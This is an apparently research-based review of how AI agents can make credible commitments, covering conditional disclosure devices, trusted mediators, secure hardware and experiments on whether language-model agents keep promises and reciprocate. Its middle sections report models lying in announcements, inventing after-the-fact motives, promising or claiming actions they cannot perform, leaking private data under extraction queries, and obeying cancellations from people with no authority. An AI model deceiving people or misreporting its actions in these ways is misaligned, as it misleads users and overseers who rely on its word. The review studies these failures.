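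Evidence may also reveal more than an agent wants to prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries disputing a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 therefore expects a payoff of 0.6 from war, and a weak one 0.2.

Country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.6 of the territory, it avoids war and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, country 2 accepts if it is weak and fights if it is strong, and country 1 gets 0.68 on average. The low offer is better on average, so country 1 makes it and goes to war whenever country 2 is strong.

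A strong country 2 could let inspectors in to see its army, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.6 and then raid the weak point. If the raid took away 0.15, country 2 would be left with 0.45, less than it expects from war. So it keeps the inspectors out and the countries fight, although both could have gained from a settlement. An AI system faces the same problem if it can prove its preferences only by handing over all the weights of a neural network.

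### Disclosing only to those who reciprocate

In the poster *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses its owner's private information only if the other agent's device would disclose in return and would cooperate.

Country 2 can now admit the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and to leave the weak point alone. If the army turns out to be strong, country 2 gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than it expected from war. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, points out that the condition would be unnecessary if inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point, since a strong country would simply show its strength.

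In the general model, nature gives each player some private information, called its type. The players share the same initial beliefs about how likely each combination of types is. Each then submits a device, and each device can respond to the others. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a set of payoffs is available in equilibrium exactly when it meets two requirements:

- **Feasibility.** Some joint plan, which may use a shared lottery and may depend on everyone's type, produces the payoffs.
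- **Interim individual rationality.** Each player, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their worst to punish it.

A player can't lie about its type, so the plan no longer has to be incentive compatible. In the joint project, the harshest punishment is refusing to build, which leaves the punished agent with 0. Under the original contract, a high-value agent expects 2.8 and a low-value agent expects 0, so the contract meets both requirements and the agents can build every worthwhile project.

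The proof gives each player a device that discloses its owner's type and carries out its part of the plan if all the other devices are the ones the plan specifies. If one player has submitted a different device, each of the other players' devices keeps its owner's type secret from that player and joins in the punishment. The secrecy matters because a player that knew the others' types might be able to avoid the worst of the punishment. Like Tennenholtz's program, the device avoids circularity by checking the other devices rather than their actions.

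The second requirement still allows settlements that leave a country worse off than if nobody disclosed anything. Suppose the settlement gives a strong country 2 a share of 0.7 and a weak one 0.3. Country 1 then averages 0.62, less than the 0.68 it would get without disclosure. The theorem allows this because country 2 could punish country 1 by fighting whether country 2 was strong or weak, which would leave country 1 with 0.52. But a weak country 2 would rather accept 0.2 than fight, so only a commitment device could make this threat credible. If the settlement gave a weak country 2 a share of 0.2 instead, country 1 would average 0.70 and would agree without any threat. The theorem permits both settlements and provides no way to choose between them.

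### A program that decides what to disclose

A device that recognizes only specified devices has the same weakness as a program that cooperates only with its exact copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulating program, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the other program does in a simulation. Their version has to decide both whether to disclose and how to act. With two players, it works roughly as follows:

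1. To decide whether to disclose, it discloses outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and discloses if that program would disclose and carry out its part of the plan.
2. To decide how to act, it first simulates the other program's decision about disclosure. If the other would not disclose, it punishes.
3. If the other would disclose, it usually simulates the other's act too, and carries out its own part only if the other would. Occasionally it skips this second check.

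Outright cooperation is harder here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because A can't pay its share of the database without knowing whether that share is 3 or 4, which depends on B's value. The programs therefore have to stop simulating at a point where disclosure and action fit together. They do this with shared random numbers, one for each level of simulation, and the chain is sure to end once two levels in a row have numbers below ε. The programs can't tell which level they are on, so none can cooperate only in simulations.

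When all the players use this program, they always carry out the plan. A player that switches to another program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is 23 per cent of that payoff at ε = 0.1 and 2 per cent at ε = 0.01. But a run of two such numbers takes (1 + ε)/ε² levels on average, or 110 levels at ε = 0.1 and 10,100 at ε = 0.01. Each simulation also starts several others, so the method would be impractical for large AI systems unless they could reuse earlier results. The program also sometimes punishes a partner that would have cooperated, because it has to cut some simulations short.

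### What counts as proof

The theorem assumes that nobody can disclose a false type. Reading an agent's code may show what value the agent uses, but the relevant value is its owner's. An owner who values the database at 6 can write 2 into its agent before anyone inspects it. The owner then saves money even though the agent discloses everything it has and B verifies every line.

The evidence therefore has to come from outside the program. In the joint project, A can show that it is able to pay 4 by depositing 4. To qualify for the lower price, it has to show that the database is worth no more than 2 to A's owner, which is harder. Accounts can show what the owner has earned from similar projects, but the owner may have plans that don't appear in them.

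DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that inspection creates a further problem. If A shares its source code so that B can check its commitments, B may be able to read A's private information before B has disclosed anything. They suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its secrets, so that the agent can show the first without the second. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what each device would do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal standard, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability it requires.

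### A mediator that learns both sides' terms

The agents could tell their terms to a third party instead of reading each other's code. The third party would look for terms that both would accept and report only the agreement or the lack of one. It would not act for the agents, as a mediator might. A language model could fill this role even when the terms are in ordinary prose. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) proposes using a model as a trusted third party. The model would keep no memory between uses, give only answers approved in advance, and run in a system whose information flow was fixed and could be checked. According to the paper, these properties are so far only partly achievable.

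Even with secrecy, an agent can gain by lying. A high-value A still expects 3.2 if it tells the mediator that its value is low, and 2.8 if it tells the truth. The mediator has to examine evidence or apply a rule that makes honesty the better choice, such as the lottery.

The mediator also can't keep everything secret. If it tells A to pay 4, A learns that B reported a low value. The answer "no deal" can be just as revealing. If A is honest and has a high value, it hears "no deal" only when the lottery has cancelled the project, so it could go back to B and offer to pay 4 after all. Any price that depends on B's value reveals something about that value. The mediator can still protect the documents B used to prove its value, including any weak points they contain.

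*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to inventions. An investor won't pay for an invention without seeing it, but an investor who has seen it can use the idea without paying. In the proposed scheme, an AI agent for each side negotiates inside secure hardware. If the agents agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes everything. The model divides the gain from a deal equally, so an inventor who could earn 40 per cent of the invention's value without a deal gets 70 per cent with one. Inventions suit this arrangement better than preferences do, because the investor's agent can test whether a device works, but no test inside the hardware can show how much an owner wants a database.

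### Whom the agents have to trust

Secure hardware of this kind signs a fingerprint of the code it runs and also hides the program's data from the computer's operator. The agents therefore have to trust the chip's maker with their secrets, instead of each other or the operator. *Conditional Recall* lists several attacks that researchers have demonstrated on such hardware, including ones that infer secrets from the timing of operations or patterns of memory use.

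Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among hardware from several providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to recover it. The colluders would split the secret's value equally if the breach went undetected, and each would pay a penalty *C* if anyone detected it. If each provider's part in a breach has a one in two chance of detection, the scheme can protect a secret worth up to *C* when one provider could recover it alone, and up to 21*C* when three would have to collude. This assumes the chances of detection are independent, which may not be true if all three providers have the same flaw.

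Another protocol, in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), needs no special hardware and uses three mediators. One proposes agreements, and the other two evaluate them using fragments of each agent's private information. For example, A could split its value of 6 into 41 and −35 and give one number to each evaluator. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but the two evaluators could recover all the private information by combining their fragments, so the agents have to trust them not to collude.

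Even hardware that works perfectly can't stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested three small language models on tasks that included finding the entries that several parties' private lists shared, much as a mediator looks for terms that both sides accept. When a party sent queries designed to extract the others' entries, two of the models leaked them at least 99 per cent of the time and the third did so 49 per cent of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second stage that checked each answer and reworded any that revealed private information. The leak rate fell to between 2 and 4 per cent, although one model became noticeably worse at the task. If each query still had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, at least one of twenty queries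 would succeed 46 per cent of the time, so the mediator should limit how often each party can ask.

The agents also have to recognize when disclosure is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and a judging model scored how much they revealed from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told there was no secure hardware and 0.45 when they were told there was. A successful check of the hardware raised the average only to 0.47; seven models revealed more and three revealed less. After a failed check, all ten revealed less and the average fell to 0.09.

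These models responded almost as much to an unsupported claim of security as to a claim backed by a successful check. A dishonest operator could exploit this by claiming that the hardware is secure without offering a way to check. Bottazzi and Park simulated the checks and ran nothing in secure hardware, and an agent may have had other reasons to hold back. But the results suggest that an owner shouldn't leave this decision to the agent. Ordinary software can verify the chip's signature and withhold the secret from the agent until the check succeeds.

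## Whether language-model agents keep their promises

Agents would have less need for deposits, mediators and secure hardware if they usually kept their word without them. When B has to move first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it only needs to think that A will probably cooperate in return, whether to avoid a penalty or because A's training has made it reliable.

A promise can go wrong in several ways. It is unkept if the agent doesn't do what it said, whatever the reason. It is insincere if the agent made it without intending to keep it. It is misunderstood if the listener takes it to mean something the speaker didn't, such as hearing a forecast as an obligation. An agent can forget a promise it made sincerely, or change its mind and keep one it made insincerely. A penalty may deter insincere promises, but clearer wording does more to prevent misunderstandings, and reminders do more to prevent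 forgetting.

### Announcements the models did not choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games for three to five players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, three versions of GPT-5 and two of Qwen3. In one game, fishermen share a lake and each catches up to five fish. If they catch more than three each on average, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. The researchers told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its "actual action". Each game had a single round, and departing from an announcement carried no penalty.

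On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so in 29 per cent, and the other eight models in 54 to 68 per cent.

It is unclear how many of these departures count as broken promises, because the researchers wrote the announcements. They did this so that every model would face the same situations, and they argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own. But the model had no record of making the announcement and no reason of its own for making it. In the prompt, the researchers told the model to maximize its own outcome, and they didn't call the announcement a promise or mention that anyone was relying on it.

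The rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers gave the models every possible announcement equally often, so an agent that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. Its average would be 66.7 per cent, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate in groups of three, four and five. The overall figure of 56.6 per cent therefore suggests that most models gave an assigned announcement little weight. Qwen3-30B gave it much more, and in the Public Goods game it never departed from its announcement, although it would usually have gained by doing so.

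Some of the broken promises helped everyone. Suppose the model has announced that it will catch two fish and two other fishermen have announced four each. The total would be ten, one more than the lake can bear. If the model catches one fish instead, it saves the lake and everyone's catch but still breaks its word. The models broke their word 72.9 per cent of the time when doing so would benefit them individually without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense.

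These categories assume that the other players do what they announced. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0, the others get 1 if anyone volunteers, and everyone gets −5 if nobody does. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can withdraw without apparent harm. If both withdraw for this reason, everyone gets −5.

### Whether the models noticed

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 departures from announced actions and score how much awareness of breaking a promise each one showed. They conclude that most of the models usually broke promises without stating any awareness of it, but their detailed scores support a weaker claim. The explanation did not mention the announcement in 49.6 per cent of cases. This share ranged from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini, and was above half for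 only three of the nine models. In another 4 per cent of cases, the explanation mentioned the announcement but did not acknowledge departing from it.

A model that doesn't mention its announcement may still have taken it into account, since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. Explanations that do mention it can also mislead. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught five fish after being told in the prompt that it had announced it would catch none. It explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". This explanation received the highest awareness score, but Claude could not have had that motive, because it hadn't chosen the announcement. It seems to have made up a reason to fit the prompt.

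This experiment therefore measures departures from an announcement, but it can't show whether a promise was insincere. To test sincerity, researchers need a promise the model made itself and some evidence of what it planned at the time.

### Announcements the models made themselves

A second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supplies both. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions in private. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 trials for each combination of model and game.

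The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups made up of a single model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** (diners split the bill equally) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| **El Farol Bar** (going out pays only if under half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** (the lake) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29% | 62% | 66% |
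| **Public Goods** (a shared pot grows by half) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| **Weakest Link** (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in Weakest Link, but it had no reason to break one. Each player in that game chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and if everyone else chooses 5, a player does worse by choosing less. All the Claude agents announced and chose 5. Farrell and Rabin's two colleagues could trust each other about the restaurant for the same reason.

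The Diner's Dilemma, a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, is a better test because players gain by breaking a promise. Five diners split the bill equally, and each orders either an expensive dish, which is worth 10 to them and costs 8, or a cheap one, which is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, so the switch is worth 3.8 whatever the others order. But each diner gets only 2 if everyone orders the expensive dish, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

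In the first round, every Claude agent and nine in ten GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. The GPT agents kept doing this throughout. The Claude agents broke only 6 per cent of their announcements in the second round and between 12 and 28 per cent after that, but they still defected by ordering the expensive dish, which they now usually announced beforehand.

Claude did better in the Public Goods game. Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 8 per cent in the last. Their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so by the end they were contributing about two of their five tokens. GPT agents went from breaking 97 per cent of their announcements to breaking 5 per cent, but their average payoff ended at 5.03, so they were contributing almost nothing. B can plan more easily around an agent that announces it will defect than around one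 that lies about it, but B still gets no cooperation.

The prompt may have raised these rates. It told the agents to maximize their own outcome, and the planning stage asked separately what they would do and what they would say. An agent might take this as a hint that the two could differ.

### Broken announcements that did no harm

Llama agents broke their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma as often as GPT agents did, but in the opposite direction. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 each, almost the full reward for cooperation, while the GPT agents averaged 2.00. A measure of trustworthiness based only on broken announcements would not distinguish the Llama agents, which cooperated almost every time, from the GPT agents, which never did.

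Shi and colleagues don't explain why Llama did this. It didn't reduce the agents' payoffs, but it did affect how they rated one another. On a scale where 1 means a player will definitely defect or lie, the Llama agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, even though they had cooperated round after round. They seem to have based their trust on whether the other agent's actions matched its words, and ignored how much they had benefited from those actions. An agent that used such scores to choose its partners could turn away a reliable cooperator.

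Agents can also do worse by keeping an announcement than by breaking it. In the El Farol Bar game, an agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if fewer than half the group go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home earns 0. In the first round, all the Llama agents announced that they would go, and then all stayed at home. Each would have lost 5 by going as announced. The group could still have done better, since two of them could have gone and earned 10 each.

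In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98 of the 100 Llama agents and 60 of the 100 Claude agents said they would volunteer. None of them did, so every agent received −5. Each agent may have reasoned that with so many others volunteering, it didn't need to.

### Which promises were insincere

The private plans help separate insincere promises from sincere ones that agents later dropped. Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement, and impulsive if the plan matched the announcement and only the final act differed. Across all the single-model groups, about 79 per cent of breaches were premeditated.

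The share of breaches that were premeditated varied a great deal. GPT premeditated almost all of its breaches in the Diner's Dilemma but only 4.5 per cent of those in the Volunteer's Dilemma. An agent in that game can sincerely say that it will volunteer, hear others say the same, and decide that it is no longer needed. Agents also kept some promises that they had not intended to keep. In 22 per cent of cases in the El Farol Bar game, Claude planned one act, announced another and then did what it had announced.

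The plans are better evidence of what the model intended than explanations written afterwards, but they aren't conclusive. Like an explanation, a plan is text that the model generates, and it may not reflect the process that produces the choice. The researchers also showed each agent its own plan again before its final decision, which may have encouraged it to follow the plan instead of the announcement. Insincerity in this sense includes Llama's harmless announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, so an insincere agent wasn't necessarily trying to exploit anyone.

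### Whether different models misunderstood each other

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models, and they think the agents in these groups misunderstood each other. When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, its payoff averaged 0.82 a round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, or one GPT agent joined four Claude agents, all five ordered the expensive dish and got about 2.

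According to Shi and colleagues, Llama acts as if announcements were binding, so it orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude act as if announcements were non-binding, so they order the expensive dish whatever anyone says. On this account, Llama could be exploited without anyone intending it, because the models interpret the same announcements differently.

The payoffs fit this account poorly. If the other four always order the expensive dish, a Llama agent gets 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering the cheap one. An average of 0.82 then means it ordered the cheap dish in 31 per cent of rounds, and that rate also gives the others' average of 2.37. The same calculation for the Claude group gives 52 per cent.

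The GPT agents broke 79 per cent of their announcements. Since they always ordered the expensive dish, they must have announced the cheap one in those cases. The Claude agents broke only 14 per cent, so they usually said they would order the expensive dish. Llama ordered the cheap dish less often among the GPT agents than among the Claude agents, even though the GPT agents made far more false promises. This suggests that trusting false promises was not the main reason Llama lost money.

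A simpler explanation is that Llama partly kept up the habit it showed among copies of itself. In the Claude group, it announced the expensive dish about 80 per cent of the time but ordered the cheap one about half the time. That combination works well only when the other four do the same.

Llama outscored GPT in groups of two Llama and three GPT agents, with reported averages of 4.38 and 1.53. A large gap can arise without exploitation. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent that announced first averaged 7.40 while its four Llama companions averaged 0.04, but Llama agents had earned no more than that in all-Llama groups.

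The experiment therefore can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in habits. The researchers didn't tell the agents what an announcement meant or ask how they understood it. A direct test would be to tell some groups that announcements are binding and others that they are not, and see whether the gap closes. Shi and colleagues suggest a test with explicit instructions of this kind.

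Neither experiment includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models or a Claude model later than Opus 4.6, so the rates may not hold for newer systems. Two studies from October 2026 do include GPT-6 models, but they concern promises an assistant makes to people, and the assistant gains nothing by breaking them.

### Promises the agent has no means to keep

A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise to act later that the agent's tools and operating set-up give it no way to carry out. They gave 293 requests, such as one for a reminder about the rent, to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3.

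With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, promising something they couldn't do in 37.2 per cent and claiming to have done it already in 8.7 per cent. The program that labelled the responses overcounted failures. When Tang and colleagues discounted the cases that human reviewers would probably reject, the rate was still at least 31.5 per cent. They wrote about half of the requests from templates, and those produced more failures than requests taken from real voice commands.

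The researchers then told the models in plain sentences what they could and couldn't do between messages. The failure rate fell to 25.0 per cent, which suggests that many of the original promises came from a mistaken picture of the agent's own abilities. The failure rate was 14.8 per cent when the models had a scheduling tool but no explanation, and adding the explanation made no difference. Some of the remaining failures were promises the agent could have kept. In 7.6 per cent of the cases where keeping the promise required the scheduler, the agent promised a reminder and never set it.

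Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses, mostly because it openly said when it couldn't do what the user wanted. The same model judged the responses, including its own, but the gap is large enough that bias in the judging is unlikely to explain all of it.

These promises may go unkept even when they are sincere and understood. The user understands "I'll remind you tomorrow", and the model may not intend to deceive. Inability to deliver is also the easiest defect for another agent to detect in advance, because it doesn't depend on what the promiser intends. If A's operator gives B an accurate list of A's tools, B can check whether A can deliver before relying on its promise.

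An agent may also promise something that only someone else can do, such as a call from a colleague, when that person hasn't agreed to it. The favours that agents offered in *Trilemma* may be promises of this kind, because an employee would have to do the work. An agent that receives such an offer should check whether the employee has agreed.

### Promises dropped on the wrong person's word

An agent that can keep a promise may still let someone talk it out of doing so. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests this with conditional promises. For example, an assistant tells Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request, and a later message announces that the agenda is final. The experimenters wrote the promise, as in the first of the Shi studies, but here it appears in the conversation as the assistant's own earlier message. They ran six models through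 1,080 test episodes.

The models acted before the condition was met in at most 10 per cent of the scored runs. They were much worse at tracking whether the promise was still in force. The table shows three kinds of error when the assistant had no instructions about who may cancel a promise.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Carried it out after the person owed it cancelled | Dropped it after a direct cancellation by a colleague with no right to cancel |
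|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 8% | 69% | Not listed separately |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 31% | 0% | 89% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 17% | 0% | 83% |

The small Qwen model typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few messages later. The larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from almost anyone. Most errors in the first column came from forgetting or from incomplete instructions. One of the six tasks was to post an announcement, but Alice had not supplied the text, so some models asked for it instead of posting.

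A competitor could exploit the larger models' habit. If A has promised to help B, the competitor could tell A that B no longer needs the help, and A might drop the promise without asking B. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when the cancellation came from a bot, and checked with the person it had promised in 97 per cent of those runs.

The opposite trick also worked on five of the six models. When Alice had cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead after all, these models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs, often acting immediately without waiting for the agenda. The sixth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, obeyed the colleague in 8 per cent of runs.

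The experimenters could tell forgetting from deference by giving the agent a paragraph saying that only the person who made the request, or someone that person named, could cancel it. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy then rose from 50 to 81 per cent. The small Qwen model carried out promises after a valid cancellation about as often as before, so its main problem was not ignorance of the rule.

A written record helped with that problem. The experimenters gave five of the models a ledger in which to note each promise, who it was owed to and whether it was still open. Without the rule about who may cancel, the ledger reduced the rate at which the small Qwen model carried out promises cancelled by Alice or someone she had named from 67 to 6 per cent. But the models also recorded between 42 and 85 per cent of cancellations from people who had no right to make them, and then acted on these entries. GPT-6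 Luna, which made both kinds of error, reached 83 per cent accuracy with both the ledger and the rule, compared with 49 per cent with the rule alone.

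## Whether language-model agents respond to what others do

If agent A tells agent B "I will cooperate if you do", this gives B a reason to cooperate only if A would act differently when B defects. Suppose one agent cooperates with everyone, and another cooperates only with agents that cooperate. When each plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate in every round, so their records look the same. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, B does better to defect against the unconditional cooperator and to cooperate with the conditional one.

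To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change only the partner's conduct and see how much the model's behavior changes. The size of the change matters because, as when B tests a copy of A's program, B should cooperate only if doing so raises the probability that A cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. In many experiments, models play copies of themselves and researchers record the results, which gives only indirect evidence of how much a model responds to its partner.

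### Own moves and partners' moves

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, recorded 10,000 Prisoner's Dilemmas of ten rounds each. Each game paired two copies of the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B or Grok 4.20. The main purpose was to test whether multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, would change how the models played. It did. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent over ten scales, and Claude's only from 37 to 45 per cent.

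The researchers also sorted each move by what had happened in the previous round. Let *p*(CD) be the chance that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and define *p*(CC), *p*(DC) and *p*(DD) in the same way, with the agent's own move first. Two averages then separate the influence of the partner's last move from that of the agent's own:

- **Reciprocity** is [*p*(CC) + *p*(DC)]/2 − [*p*(CD) + *p*(DD)]/2, or how much more often the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated.
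- **Persistence** is [*p*(CC) + *p*(CD)]/2 − [*p*(DC) + *p*(DD)]/2, or how much more often the agent cooperates after it has cooperated itself.

Tit for tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. An agent that repeats its own last move nine times out of ten, whatever its partner does, has a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 0.8.

Looking only at the rounds in which the two moves differed is misleading, because the agent's own last move changes along with its partner's. If an agent has a persistence of 0.5 and a reciprocity of 0.3, *p*(CD) exceeds *p*(DC) by 0.2. The agent then seems to reward defection, although for a given last move of its own, it cooperates more after its partner cooperates.

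Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, by a modest margin for Claude and a much larger one for the others. Reciprocity was positive in every model except Qwen, which cooperated less after its partner had cooperated. Few agents followed a recognizable conditional rule. Han and colleagues matched each agent's ten moves to the most similar of four simple rules, but about 95 per cent of the sequences they labelled tit for tat did not fit any of the four exactly.

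A group of agents can show high persistence even if no agent reacts to its own last move. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, an agent that has just cooperated is certain to cooperate again, so the group has a persistence of 1. Something like this may have happened here, because the researchers told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. Qwen cooperated far more often when they told it that it was selfish. Positive reciprocity also doesn't prove that one agent influenced the other, since two copies with the same prompt may move alike for the same reasons.

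### Scripted partners

The best direct evidence comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the agents' partners with fixed scripts. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose their remaining units with probability *p*. Players who split the target equally contribute 20 units each and keep 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects 40(1 − *p*), so the group does better by reaching the target only when *p* is above 50 per cent.

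The models were the same ones Han and colleagues used, except that GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.4 Nano. They looked cooperative when grouped with copies of themselves. Almost every Gemini agent contributed exactly 2 in every round, and every Gemini group reached the target. But all the models except Grok contributed nearly the same amount at every risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, half the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

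Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk, where a contribution helps nobody. Claude gave 20.9 units on average, Gemini 20.0, Qwen 18.0 and Grok 37.4, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Extreme caution could explain paying 20 to remove a small risk, but it can't explain contributing at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues reworded the prompt neutrally and said that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 at a risk of 10 per cent. Under that prompt, only Luna went from a low contribution at 10 per cent (7.7) to an equal share at 90 per cent (20.1).

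In separate questions, the researchers asked the models which plan had the higher average payoff: giving an equal share and reaching the target, or giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed about the same.

Each model then played with five scripted partners. If the partners always gave 0, the model could not reach the target alone. If they always gave 4, they would reach it without the model. In both cases, the model did best by giving nothing. The table shows how many units each model gave before and after the outcome was settled, meaning that the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it.

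| Model | Before: partners give 0 | Before: partners give 4 | After: partners give 0 | After: partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Luna** | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Claude** | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Gemini** | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen** | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| **Grok** | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

For every model but Grok, the partners' script explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with the script each explained at most 5 per cent. But most models did not respond to their partners as "I will if you will" requires. Only Claude gave much more to generous partners than to partners that gave nothing (15.3 units against 7.8). Gemini gave roughly 2 units a round in both cases until the outcome was settled. Qwen gave more when its partners gave nothing, which fits its negative reciprocity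 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Luna also did the opposite of reciprocating, but for a better reason. It gave least when its partners had made its contribution unnecessary. A player maximizing its payoff should contribute when its contribution decides the outcome, which may not be when others contribute.

The early contributions are hard to judge because the models didn't know that their partners were following scripts, and might have been trying to find out what those partners would do. That can't explain the large contributions Qwen and Grok made after the outcome was settled, though some of these may have been arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed past contributions but not the total.

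### What happens to habitual cooperators

A fixed habit can work well among copies of the same model and fail when one partner behaves differently. Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen agent in a group with five Gemini agents, and the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents gave just enough for the group to succeed if everyone did the same, so a single missed contribution could make the group miss the target. Qwen usually gave 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth.

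Agents that give too much protect the group against this, but others can rely on them and give less. Luna gave only 10.5 units on average when grouped with five Grok agents. Every other model earned more than Grok when the two shared a group, because all players in a group face the same outcome and those that contribute less keep more.

This affects which models would spread if owners copied the highest earner. In a simulation with a single group of six, Qwen did best, and at a risk of 90 per cent the groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if models had been chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini, which habitually contributed an equal share, did best at moderate and high risk. Habitual cooperation can therefore survive, depending on whom the agents meet.

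### Comparison with a conditional cooperator

People who contribute to a shared pool usually start by giving about half of what they have and give less in later rounds. Conditional cooperation can produce this decline. For example, if everyone gives a fifth less than the group's average in the previous round, contributions fall from 48 per cent of the maximum to about 6 per cent by the tenth round, even though everyone is responding to the others.

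Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared small open-weight language models with a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators. Four players each received 20 points a round for ten rounds, and each point they put in a shared pool returned 0.4 points to every player. The program's contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of the maximum. Of the eleven language models with enough data, only Qwen3-32B contributed less at the end than at the start, while three contributed the same and seven contributed more. Eight matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last.

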